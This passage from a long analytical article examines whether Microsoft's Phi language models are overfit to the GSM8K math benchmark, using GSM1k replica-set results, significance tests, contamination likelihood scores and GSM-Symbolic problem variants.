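| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 75.3% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.0% | 91.8% | −0.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5% | 78.5% | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.5% | −2.3 |

The row labeled "phi-1" probably shows results for phi-1.5. Phi-1 is a coding model, and the revised paper gives nearly identical figures for phi-1.5. The row's GSM8K score of 32.4% is also close to the 30.6% that phi-1.5 scored in a test by the Hugging Face user hacky.

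All four Phi models did worse on the new problems. The standard error of each gap is just under 2 points, so even the smallest gap, 4.8 points, is unlikely to be due to chance. Phi-3-mini-4k had the fifth-largest gap of the 65 models in the full results. The largest, 13.5 points, was for a version of Mistral 7B that other researchers had trained specifically for math.

The two versions of Phi-3-mini differ mainly in how much text they can take in at once. They did equally well on GSM1k, but the 4k version scored 4 points higher on GSM8K. If that difference is real, the 4k version has an advantage on the public test that does not carry over to new problems. But the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the 4k version's larger gap between GSM8K and GSM1k scores may not be typical of Phi-3.

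Phi-3-mini-4k scored 2 points higher than GPT-3.5 on GSM8K but 7 points lower on GSM1k. If GSM1k were simply harder, both models' scores would be expected to drop, but GPT-3.5 scored almost the same on both tests. GPT-3.5 also wrote phi-1's textbooks and exercises, so a student model can have a gap between the two tests even if a likely teacher has none. However, Scale AI may have tested a different version of GPT-3.5 from the one Microsoft used.

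Phi looks less unusual beside other small or mid-strength models. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta did not build on the textbook recipe, scored within about a point of Phi-3-mini-128k on both sets. Eleven of the 65 models scored between 50% and 65% on GSM8K. Their scores dropped by 2.1 to 10.1 points on GSM1k, with a median of 7.1, so Phi-2's drop of 7.4 is ordinary. Every model that scored between 40% and 70% on GSM8K did worse on GSM1k. Either overfitting was widespread among these models, or GSM1k is somewhat harder for them.

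This comparison matters more to the dispute over synthetic data than the size of Phi's gap alone. By the developers' argument, Phi should lose no more accuracy than comparable models trained on organic data. Phi-2 and Phi-3-mini-128k come close to that standard, but Phi-3-mini-4k does not. The comparison is imperfect because most companies had not disclosed their training data, and some of the other models may also have learned from synthetic math problems.

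The scoring program adds some uncertainty because it marked correct answers wrong if the model did not present them like the examples. When Scale AI later had people pick out the answers by hand, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k instead of 82.5%, a difference the company attributes to "chattiness". Most of the errors first counted against Claude 3 Opus were therefore about format, so its gap of −2.3 is weak evidence about whether GSM1k is easier. Other models changed much less, with Llama 3 70B Instruct rising from 87.6% to 90.1% and Mistral Large from 85.3% to 87.5%. Scale AI's published ranking does not include Phi.

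### Overfit, but able to reason

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Phi and Mistral families are systematically overfit, because nearly every release and size scores higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k. They put more weight on this pattern than on any single model's score. For Phi, the pattern consists of four results, two of them from versions of the same model.

The researchers found little or no overfitting in the strongest models, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and offer two possible reasons. The companies behind these models may be more careful to keep test problems out of the training data, or the models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers lean toward the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and they think it unlikely that Mistral would have protected only its largest model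 from contamination.

Mistral Large and Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, two models from the same company, scored about the same on GSM8K, but Mistral Large scored 9 points higher on GSM1k. The fresh test therefore also revealed a difference that someone choosing between them by their GSM8K scores would have missed.

Zhang and colleagues also stress that an overfit model can still reason. Their example is Phi-2, which solved about as many GSM1k problems in the first results (49.5%) as Llama 2 70B (51.6%), a model with more than 25 times as many parameters. Phi-2 cannot have memorized the answers, because Microsoft trained it before the problems were written.

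Phi also kept most of its advantage over other small models on GSM1k. Phi-2, with fewer than half as many parameters as Mistral 7B, led it by 19 points on GSM8K and by 14 on GSM1k. Phi-3-mini-4k, with 3.8 billion parameters, matched Llama 3 8B Instruct on the new problems. Phi's GSM8K scores overstated how well it solved new problems of this kind, but it was still very good at them for its size.

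The results do not establish why Phi lost accuracy. The researchers compared each model's gap with how readily it reproduces GSM8K, and the comparison suggests that memorized test problems are only part of the explanation. They revised their scores later in 2024, and the largest gap they report fell from 13 points to 8.

### How the press and researchers responded

The first news reports overstated the role of memorization. Tom's Guide's *AI models are getting better at grade school math* (2024) said in its headline that the models "may be cheating", though the article also reported the researchers' view that an overfit model can still reason. Discover's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* singled out Mistral and Phi as particularly vulnerable and compared the study to the 2019 ImageNet replication. It also said models "could just be repeating the answer" they had seen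 in training. A model that only repeated answers would have scored close to zero on GSM1k, but Phi-3-mini solved more than two thirds of the problems.

Researchers mostly welcomed the new test. Tom's Guide reported that Jim Fan, a scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, called GSM1k a great example of a kind of evaluation that still matters, in which a trusted outside party keeps the problems private and publishes the scores. Fan trusted Scale AI because it had no language model of its own to promote. But the company sells data prepared by people, which competes with synthetic data, so there is reason for other groups to repeat the test, though not to dismiss the figures. The machine learning conference NeurIPS later accepted the paper by Zhang and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of its papers.

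In *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation*, the researcher Sebastian Ruder warned that synthetic data can lead to overfitting if it happens to reflect the questions in a test rather than the wider range of uses for a model, and he gave the GSM1k results for Phi and Mistral as an example. This is a reasonable hypothesis about Phi, but GSM1k does not test it, because its creators compared finished models without varying their training data. Mistral's results do not clearly support it either, since Mistral had not said it trained its models on synthetic textbooks.

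Microsoft does not appear to have answered the GSM1k results directly. Later in May, after Microsoft's Build conference, two of Phi's developers, Sébastien Bubeck and Ronen Eldan, defended synthetic data in an interview with Turing Post, but GSM1k did not come up. Eldan said the developers had been very surprised by how capable small models became once the data was diverse enough. Achieving that diversity was the main challenge, because a model asked only to list common-sense facts will repeat the most familiar ones and miss the obscure ones.

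If a teacher model repeats familiar word problems in the same way, its exercises may resemble GSM8K, as Phi's critics suspect. Eldan worked harder on diversity in response, which should reduce this risk, but the interview includes no figures on how well that worked in math.

Using benchmark scores to guide the choice of data could also cause a gap, and Bubeck's account of phi-1 is relevant to this possibility. The team chose coding partly because HumanEval made progress simple to measure, and it aimed for the highest HumanEval score it could get with a small model. The score rose by about 10 points a week, and the team stopped after a month, when the score reached 50%. However, Bubeck was describing code and did not say whether the team used GSM8K in the same way for the later models.

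## The revised GSM1k results and the possible causes of the gap

Most of Phi's gaps shrank when Zhang and colleagues revised their paper. Phi-3-mini-4k's fell the most, from 9.8 points to 4.0.

### What changed between the two versions

The first version used 1,250 problems, and the revision uses the final 1,205. The researchers also corrected the list of 50 example problems printed with the first version, because some came from an unfinished draft of GSM1k. One of the problems they dropped is hard to parse. It asks how many more red balls Bradley needs "to double the number of red balls compared to" his yellow and green ones.

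The researchers also raised the maximum answer length from 256 tokens to 1,000 because some models reached the limit before they finished reasoning. When a response is cut off, its last number is usually an intermediate result, so the scoring program marks the problem wrong.

Such limits can have large effects. *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (2026) tested Phi-4-mini and a small Qwen model from Alibaba on word problems. With a limit of 300 tokens, Phi-4-mini solved 92% and the Qwen model 64%. With 512 tokens, both solved 96%. The results at 300 tokens alone would have made Phi-4-mini look much better at math.

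Zhang and colleagues do not say how much each change contributed to the smaller gaps, but the change in the problem set is probably not enough to explain Phi-3-mini-4k's result. The model had solved 68.4% of 1,250 problems, or 855. If the final set is the old one minus 45 problems, and the model had failed all 45, its score would rise to 855 ÷ 1,205 = 71.0%. That would reduce the gap by 2.6 points, but the actual reduction was 5.8 points.

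The longer answer limit is a plausible cause of the rest. Microsoft trained Phi-3-mini to follow instructions and chat, which tends to make a model's answers longer, but did not train phi-1.5 or Phi-2 this way. The gaps of the two Phi-3-mini models shrank by about 5 points each, while Phi-2's shrank by 1 point and phi-1.5's hardly changed. However, Llama 3 8B Instruct is also a chat model, and its gap stayed at 6.2 points.

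### The gaps of six Phi models

The revised paper covers six Phi models, including two versions of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two prompts. The standard prompt contains five solved problems from GSM8K's training set, and the other contains eight solved problems from elsewhere. The table shows the accuracy gaps in percentage points and whether each gap is statistically significant at the 5% level in a two-tailed test. It includes two other models for comparison.

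| Model | Gap, standard prompt | Significant | Gap, prompt without GSM8K examples | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 6.3 | yes | 3.4 | no |
| phi-1.5 | 5.1 | yes | 5.0 | yes |
| Phi-3-medium-128k | 4.4 | yes | −0.5 | no |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 4.0 | yes | 0.7 | no |
| Phi-3-medium-4k | 2.0 | no | 1.8 | no |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 1.1 | no | 3.5 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 6.2 | yes | 2.3 | no |
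| GPT-4o | 0.2 | no | −1.2 | no |

With the standard prompt, all six Phi models do worse on the new problems. The two older models have the largest gaps, averaging 5.7 points, while the four Phi-3 models average 2.9. With the other prompt, these averages fall to 4.2 and 1.4.

The differences among the four Phi-3 models are probably not meaningful, because ranking the models by gap gives exactly opposite orders with the two prompts. Phi-3-medium-128k has the largest gap with the standard prompt, but with the other prompt it does slightly better on the new problems than on the old ones. In the first results, Phi-3-mini-4k seemed much more overfit than Phi-3-mini-128k. In the revised results, its gap is still larger than Phi-3-mini-128k's with the standard prompt, but smaller with the other.

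Llama 3 8B Instruct has a larger gap than five of the six Phi models with the standard prompt and three of the six with the other prompt. By this comparison, Phi is no more overfit than a small model trained without the textbook recipe. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the table, has almost no gap.

### Could the gaps be due to chance?

A two-proportion Z-test measures how surprising a gap would be if a model were equally good at both kinds of problem. It divides the gap by its standard error:

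Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's accuracies on GSM8K and GSM1k, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems in each, and p is its accuracy on both sets combined. With the standard prompt, Phi-2 solved about 57% of the 1,319 GSM8K problems and just over half of the 1,205 GSM1k problems, so p is about 0.54. The standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 × (1/1,319 + 1/1,205)) = 0.0199, or about 2 percentage points. The accuracy gap is 0.063, so Z = 0.063 ÷ 0.0199 ≈ 3.2.

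If Phi-2 were equally good at both kinds of problem, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 650 such experiments (p = 0.0015). Chance in the selection of problems is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 10.2 points, so the loss could be modest or quite serious. The test also cannot distinguish overfitting from GSM1k being harder for Phi-2.

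Zhang and colleagues describe their p-values as two-tailed, which would count surprising gaps in both directions, but the printed figures are one-tailed and count only gaps in which the model does better on GSM8K. With the second prompt, for example, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 81.5% on GSM8K and 84.9% on GSM1k. Its Z is −2.29 and the paper gives a p-value of 0.989, but the two-tailed value is 0.022.

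A one-tailed test is defensible here because overfitting should make a model do better on the public problems, but it makes positive gaps more likely to count as significant. With the second prompt, Phi-2's gap of 3.4 points has a one-tailed p-value of about 0.04 and a two-tailed one of about 0.09. When the p-values are recomputed as two-tailed, four of the six Phi gaps are significant at the 5% level with the standard prompt, and two are with the second. Only phi-1.5's gap is significant with both.

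Testing many models also produces some false alarms. At the 5% level, each test has a 1 in 20 chance of showing a gap when none exists, so six tests have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if they are independent. The result for Llama 3 70B may be one, since there is no obvious reason for a model to do worse on the public problems than on new ones.

The strict Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for six Phi models is about 0.8%. With the standard prompt, the gaps of Phi-2, phi-1.5 and Phi-3-medium-128k remain significant, but Phi-3-mini-4k's does not. With the other prompt, only phi-1.5's gap is significant. Correcting for every model in the paper would lower the threshold further.

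Judging the models one at a time also ignores that nearly all the gaps point in the same direction. The average Phi gap is 3.8 points with the standard prompt and 2.3 with the other. If the six results were independent, the standard error of each average would be about 0.7 points. But all the models answered the same problems, so an unlucky draw of problems would hurt all of them together. In the worst case, averaging would leave the standard error at about 1.6 points.

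Even then, the average gap with the standard prompt is more than twice its standard error, so the Phi family probably does lose accuracy under those conditions. The average gap with the other prompt is between 1.4 and 3.4 times its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

### How the prompt affects the gap

The standard prompt draws new examples from GSM8K for each question and copies their official solutions, including the annotations for a calculator program. The other prompt always shows the same eight problems, most of them very easy. In one, three cars are in a parking lot and two more arrive, and the solution ends with "The answer is 5."

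In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues reported that the prompt without GSM8K examples reduced the gap by about 1 point on average, and by far more for some models. They suggest that GSM8K examples in the prompt make a model more likely to recall what it has memorized from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K, standard prompt | GSM8K, other prompt | GSM1k, standard prompt | GSM1k, other prompt |
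|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 78.2% | 80.1% | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| Phi-3-mini-128k | 74.2% | 81.7% | 68.3% | 75.2% |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 55.4% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 77.2% | 69.0% | 74.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.9% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 18.5% | 75.4% | 20.7% | 64.6% |

If GSM8K examples help a model recall GSM8K answers, removing the examples should lower its GSM8K score. Only Phi-2's score fell, and by just 1.5 points. Phi-3-mini-4k, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mixtral 8x22B scored higher on GSM8K without the examples. Their gaps shrank because their scores on the new problems rose even more, by almost 8 points for Phi-3-mini-4k.

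This does not rule out memorization. The second prompt may be easier for models to follow, which would raise both scores, while removing the GSM8K examples would offset part of the gain on GSM8K. But the scores are at least as consistent with the simpler explanation that something about the standard format made these models fail on new problems they could solve.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by putting GSM8K problems into the format of the second prompt. They made two such prompts, each with eight randomly chosen problems, and tested the most overfit model families. Changing only the examples changed the results considerably. They conclude that the general pattern of overfitting holds, but that the exact gap sizes and the order of the models depend heavily on the prompt. They also varied the number of GSM8K examples in the standard prompt from one to ten, and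 the models in these families had a gap at almost every setting.

A bad match between model and prompt can also hide a gap, because a model that fails most problems due to their format has little room to score higher on one set than the other. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model trained specifically for math, solved about a fifth of the problems in each set with the standard prompt and did slightly better on the new ones. With the other prompt, its accuracy on GSM8K rose to 75.4% and a gap of nearly 11 points appeared.

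To check the scoring, Zhang and colleagues had people read the answers of 11 models, none of them a Phi model. When scored by hand, Claude 3 Opus no longer did better on GSM1k (95.2%) than on GSM8K (95.5%). The researchers had cited the Claude models' higher scores on GSM1k as consistent with its problems being slightly easier, but the hand-scored results do not support that.

When people read the answers, the ten models other than CodeLlama, which is much weaker, scored on average about half a point lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The two sets therefore seem about equally hard for strong models. CodeLlama 34B Instruct still had a gap of 4.7 points, so scoring errors don't explain it. Scoring errors might explain some of Phi's gap, and reading its answers by hand would be an easy way to check.

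### Do models with larger gaps remember GSM8K?

To investigate contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured how readily each model would produce the GSM8K test set. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so anyone with access to these probabilities can feed it an existing text and see how well it predicts each part. The researchers calculated

(1/c) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

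where p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎) is the probability the model assigns to token i given all the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a score close to zero means that the model predicts the text almost perfectly. The researchers divided by characters rather than tokens because models split text into tokens in different ways.

For example, a model might split a 200-character problem into 50 tokens. If it gives each token a probability of 0.5, the logarithms add up to 50 × (−0.693) = −34.7, and the score is −34.7 ÷ 200 = −0.173. If the problem appeared often in its training data and it gives each token a probability of 0.9, the score is −0.026.

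Models with higher scores tended to have larger accuracy gaps. The revised paper reports this relationship as 0.36, but calls the figure a rank correlation in one place and a squared correlation in another. A rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same models, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Its square is roughly the share of the variation in one ranking that is associated with variation in the other.

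The revised figure of 0.36 is probably the correlation itself rather than its square. The first version had the same inconsistency, with a value of 0.32 and a p-value of 0.03. A correlation of 0.32 has about that p-value with around 45 models, a plausible number with accessible probabilities. If 0.32 were the square, the correlation would be 0.57 and the p-value far smaller. If 0.36 is the correlation, it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ranking of the gaps.

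Zhang and colleagues take the correlation as evidence that some models have partly memorized GSM8K. This is a reasonable suspicion, but training on many grade-school word problems could also produce the correlation without any leak. Such training would raise a model's score by making GSM8K's wording and solutions more predictable, even if the model had never seen those items, and it could also widen the model's accuracy gap. Comparing each model's score on the text of GSM8K with its score on the text of GSM1k would help separate the two explanations, because general familiarity with word problems should raise both scores, while memorization should raise only the first.

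The researchers argue that leaked test items are not the whole cause, citing models that do not fit the trend. Mixtral 8x22B had the lowest score of any model and its Instruct version had the highest, yet their gaps in the first results were almost the same, at 9.2 and 9.9 points.

Math-Shepherd, the version of Mistral 7B with the largest gap in the first results, had a fairly low score. Its developers used synthetic data to train a second model that grades each step of a solution, and used the grades to improve Math-Shepherd. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the grader passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems, even if the problems were never in the training data. Math-Shepherd's gap was just as large with the prompt that contains no GSM8K examples.

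By contrast, the Llemma models, which had trained on a few GSM8K problems, had high scores but almost no gap. A high score may therefore indicate a leak that made little difference.

From these cases, Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers can also overfit to GSM8K indirectly, by training on data similar to the benchmark or by choosing the final model based on its benchmark score. As further evidence, they note that many lesser-known models near the top of a public Hugging Face ranking that included GSM8K did substantially worse on GSM1k. They regard this as an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it.

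Both indirect routes are plausible for Phi, because it was trained on synthetic exercises and its developers used HumanEval to guide phi-1. But the GSM1k results cannot show which route mattered, or whether either did. Math-Shepherd has a large gap but does not predict the test text unusually well, so a low likelihood score for Phi would not rule out contamination.

The outliers count against one simple version of the critics' case, that Phi's gap proves somebody put GSM8K test problems into its training data. They also make a search for copied test items much less reassuring for the developers, because even if it found none, the training exercises might still have resembled the public problems more closely than the new ones. Settling whether they did would require comparing models that differ only in their training exercises.

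### The release of GSM1k and later Phi models

Zhang and colleagues planned to publish GSM1k early if three open models reached 95%. When Scale AI retired its GSM1k ranking in January 2025, only Llama 3.1 405B had done so, with 95.6%. The next-best open model, Mistral Large 2, had scored 93.9%.

Scale AI published the GSM1k problems and answers on its Hugging Face account. Jeff Da, one of the researchers, uploaded the files in about March 2025, but the company may have made them public later. It is therefore unclear whether they appeared before or after the promised date of June 2025, though anyone could download them by February 2026. The researchers had also withheld a few finished problems to help detect leaks, and they promised to publish these with the rest.

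Writing another fresh set for newer models would be expensive. Scale AI paid about $180,000 to write GSM1k, check it and test its difficulty. But Microsoft released Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4 before the GSM1k upload, so GSM1k should still be fresh for both. Neither the revised paper nor Scale AI's ranking gives a GSM1k score for either model. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) includes Phi-3.5-mini but uses altered GSM8K problems rather than a fresh replica set.

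Testing these models on GSM1k would still be useful, though a small gap would be hard to detect. If Phi-4 solved about 95% of GSM8K, the standard error of its gap would be about 0.9 points, so only a gap of more than 1.7 points would be significant at the 5% level.

The scoring would need even more care than in 2024. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Between 95.8% and 98.3% of its GSM8K responses contained no final answer that the scoring program could use. If GSM1k were run the same way, the model would probably score close to zero on both sets, and the gap would be close to zero whether or not the model had overfit.

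## Phi on GSM8K problems with changed numbers and added clauses

Researchers can look for overfitting by altering GSM8K problems instead of writing new ones like those in GSM1k. An altered problem has new names, new numbers or an extra clause, but otherwise keeps the original wording.

Altered problems are a good test of whether a model has memorized particular items. A model that has memorized only the answer to a GSM8K problem will fail when the numbers change. One that has memorized the steps may still succeed by putting the new numbers into them, so a fresh problem is the better test in that case. An added clause can reveal that a model has learned habits that work for only one form of problem, which neither new numbers nor a fresh problem would show. Phi's critics expect it to have such habits if its training exercises cover the whole genre of grade-school word problems.

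### One problem and its variants

In one GSM8K problem, a woman gets out toys for her nephew. There are 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls came in the tube? The other toys add up to 48, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned this problem and 99 others from the GSM8K test set into templates. The toy template leaves the woman's name and all the numbers blank. A program fills in 5 to 100 toys of each of the first three kinds and a total of 100 to 500, chosen so that the answer is between 85 and 200.

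In one version, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238. The steps are the same as before, and the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Mistral 7B Instruct added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, subtracted in the wrong order, and concluded that the problem contained an error.

The researchers also made a set called GSM-NoOp, in which each problem has an extra clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. If the toy problem had a clause describing five of the blocks as slightly smaller than the rest, the answer would still be 90, but a model that left out those five blocks would get 95. In one problem from the set, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five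 smaller kiwis and answered 185.

### Accuracy with new names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, generated 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 problems, and tested 25 models. Their prompt, like the second GSM1k prompt, contained eight easy problems with solutions. The table shows accuracy on the 100 original problems, on the versions with new names and numbers, and on the versions with an irrelevant clause.

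| Model | Parameters | Originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Phi-3-small | 7 billion | 89.0% | 83.7% | 24.5% |
| Phi-3-medium | 14 billion | 89.0% | 82.5% | 29.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | 7 billion | 56.0% | 50.0% | 15.9% |
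| Mathstral 7B | 7 billion | 80.0% | 74.0% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 9 billion | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 11.6 points and that of the four later Phi models by between 4.3 and 6.5. Mistral 7B Instruct and Mathstral, a Mistral model for math, each lost 6.0 points, and Google's Gemma 2 9B lost 7.9.

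Most models stayed close to their original accuracy when only the names were changed, but their accuracy fell when the numbers were changed. One would expect this pattern from a model that remembers final answers, since new names leave the answer unchanged, but also from a model that makes arithmetic mistakes.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made problems harder by adding clauses that change the answer. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $6 + $25 = $31. A harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the cost to $24. The hardest version also takes 25% off any bill over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

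Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4% with one added clause and to 37.5% with two. Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and 41.8%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.6% to 53.8% and 28.3%. Phi-3-mini's drop is typical of a small model. GPT-4o solved 88.0% of the problems with two added clauses.

The researchers then gave Phi-3.5 extra training on 10,000 problems with one added clause, generated from 50 separate templates. Its accuracy improved slightly on other problems with one added clause but fell on problems with two. This extra training was much narrower than Phi's textbooks and exercises, so the result is weak evidence about the original training.

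From these experiments, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that language models do not reason logically but imitate solution steps from their training data. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) notes that people still often cite the study, although the study's results describe models from 2024.

### Are the altered problems harder?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) point out in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that the template for the toy problem cannot produce the original problem, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below its ranges. They argue that some of the lost accuracy may come from mistakes with larger numbers.

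They had two models add pairs of numbers of various lengths, then used the results to estimate how often each would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with numbers from the template and 86.6% with numbers closer to the originals. The 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points Phi-3.5-mini lost across all the templates. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. The estimate covers only one of the hundred templates and may not represent the rest, but it shows that weak arithmetic alone could cause a drop of about the right size.

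Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this possibility. They chose number ranges close to the original values and found that Phi-3-medium and Gemma 2 9B add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. They also checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found that 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the altered problems.

This small difference adds up over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right would be 95.7% at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. Arithmetic could then explain about 2 of the 7.9 points that Gemma 2 9B lost, and it may explain more for smaller models. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* later confirmed that numbers in the altered problems are larger on the whole, not just in the toy template.

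### Could the drops be due to chance?

Each model's score on the originals comes from only 100 problems. Phi-3-mini scored 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 77% to 91%, which includes its 80.7% on the altered problems. Ivanova and colleagues tested all 25 models this way and found that only three, including Phi-2, did significantly worse on the altered problems.

Another of the three, the base version of Gemma 7B, may be among them because of an error in the published results. The table in *GSM-Symbolic* gives identical altered-problem scores for the base and Instruct versions of several models. It shows base Gemma 7B losing 24.4 points, but the model lost 0.3 in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, which repeated the experiment. Base Llama 3 8B gained 13.6 points in the first table and lost 7.6 in the repeat.

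Mirzadeh and colleagues had also pointed out how much scores varied among the 50 versions of the test, but chance is enough to explain the variation for Phi-3.5-mini. Its best and worst results were about 15 points apart. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each of 100 problems, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and the best and worst of 50 results would typically be about 17 points apart.

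In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reject treating each answer as a random draw. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it every time, whatever names it uses, and they show that Gemma 2 9B does not do this. They accept that the drops in accuracy would not be statistically significant under their critics' assumptions. The reply is a reasonable argument that small models are not ideal reasoners, but it doesn't help decide whether a model has an unfair advantage on the original problems.

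A more sensitive check is to compare each model's score on the original problems with the spread of its scores on the 50 altered versions. Phi-2's score on the originals is 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the altered versions, which would be very unusual if the originals were just another version. The gap is between 1.5 and 2.3 standard deviations for the Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 models, and 2.6 for Gemma 2 9B. The originals seem to be easier for most of these models, possibly because the models had seen them before or because the numbers are smaller.

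### Phi-2 writes better code than arithmetic

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* repeated the test on 20 open models, using statistics that account for which altered problems share a template. Eight models did significantly worse on the altered problems when considered individually, but only Phi-2 did after correction for testing 20 models. Its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 39.7%, a larger drop than in the original study. Phi-3.5-mini lost 7.6 points, which was significant only before the correction. The losses for Phi-3-mini (1.3 points) and Phi-3-medium (2.8 points) were not significant.

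The drop for Phi-2 largely disappeared when the model answered with a Python program. With one such prompt, it solved 63.0% of the original problems and 66.6% of the altered ones. With another, it solved 66.0% and 63.8%. Phi-2 could evidently work out the steps about equally well in both sets. The researchers conclude that its weakness is arithmetic with larger numbers.

The size of the numbers probably explains much of the drop in accuracy, but not all of it. With the original prompt, Phi-2 still did worse on the altered problems after the researchers controlled for number size. One of its failures has a different cause. In that problem, Liam hires a car from 3 PM to 9 PM, with one hour free. The first paid hour costs $13 and each later hour costs twice that, so he pays $13 + 4 × $26 = $117. Phi-2 instead doubled the price every hour and continued past the fortieth paid hour.

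The Python result does not rule out memorization either. If Phi-2 had seen the original solutions in training, remembering their calculations would help it do its own arithmetic, but would not help when Python does the arithmetic. A fair test would use new numbers no larger than the old ones.

### The irrelevant clause

Every model in *GSM-Symbolic* did much worse on problems with an irrelevant clause. Statistical error cannot explain the drops, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant in all 25 cases. *GSM-Symbolic* highlights Phi-3-mini's drop of "over 65%", meaning percentage points. The model solved 83.7% of the full GSM8K test set but only 18.0% of the problems with an irrelevant clause.

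Much of Phi-3-mini's drop reflects how high it started. On the 100 original problems, it was 11 points ahead of Llama 3 8B Instruct. With the extra clause, Phi-3-mini scored 18.0% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 18.6%. Phi-3-mini and Phi-2 each kept 21% of their original accuracy. Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mathstral, Gemma 2 9B Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini all kept 25% or 26%, and Phi-3-medium kept 33%. The smallest Phi models may be slightly more vulnerable than their peers, but the difference is small compared with how much accuracy all of these models lost.

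What this collapse measures is debatable. Nearly every number in a grade-school word problem matters, so a model trained on many of them may treat an added number as relevant too, which would be a failure of reading rather than arithmetic. Some of the added clauses are also ambiguous. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves of bread and ten muffins, then asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate 3 loaves" and two muffins. The expected answer is $90 − $30 = $60. Both o1-mini and o1-preview left out the donated items and answered $39, which a person might also do, since the "if" suggests that the donation matters.

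Solved examples did little to help the models handle irrelevant clauses, though they should have if the models were only following a convention. When Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved problems with irrelevant clauses into the prompt, Llama 3 8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. Phi-3 also improved little when the prompt instead contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause, which showed exactly the steps it needed.

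These results weaken the claim that Phi's exercises teach skills that transfer to new kinds of problems. But they don't show that synthetic data caused the poor results, since models from companies that had not adopted Microsoft's textbook method did about as badly.

### Later tests, including Phi-4

In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research found a different pattern when they tested 14 models, including Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and Phi-4, on altered GSM8K problems. They started with a Python program that solves the original problem, changed it, and ran it to get the new answer. They had GPT-4o describe most kinds of change in words.

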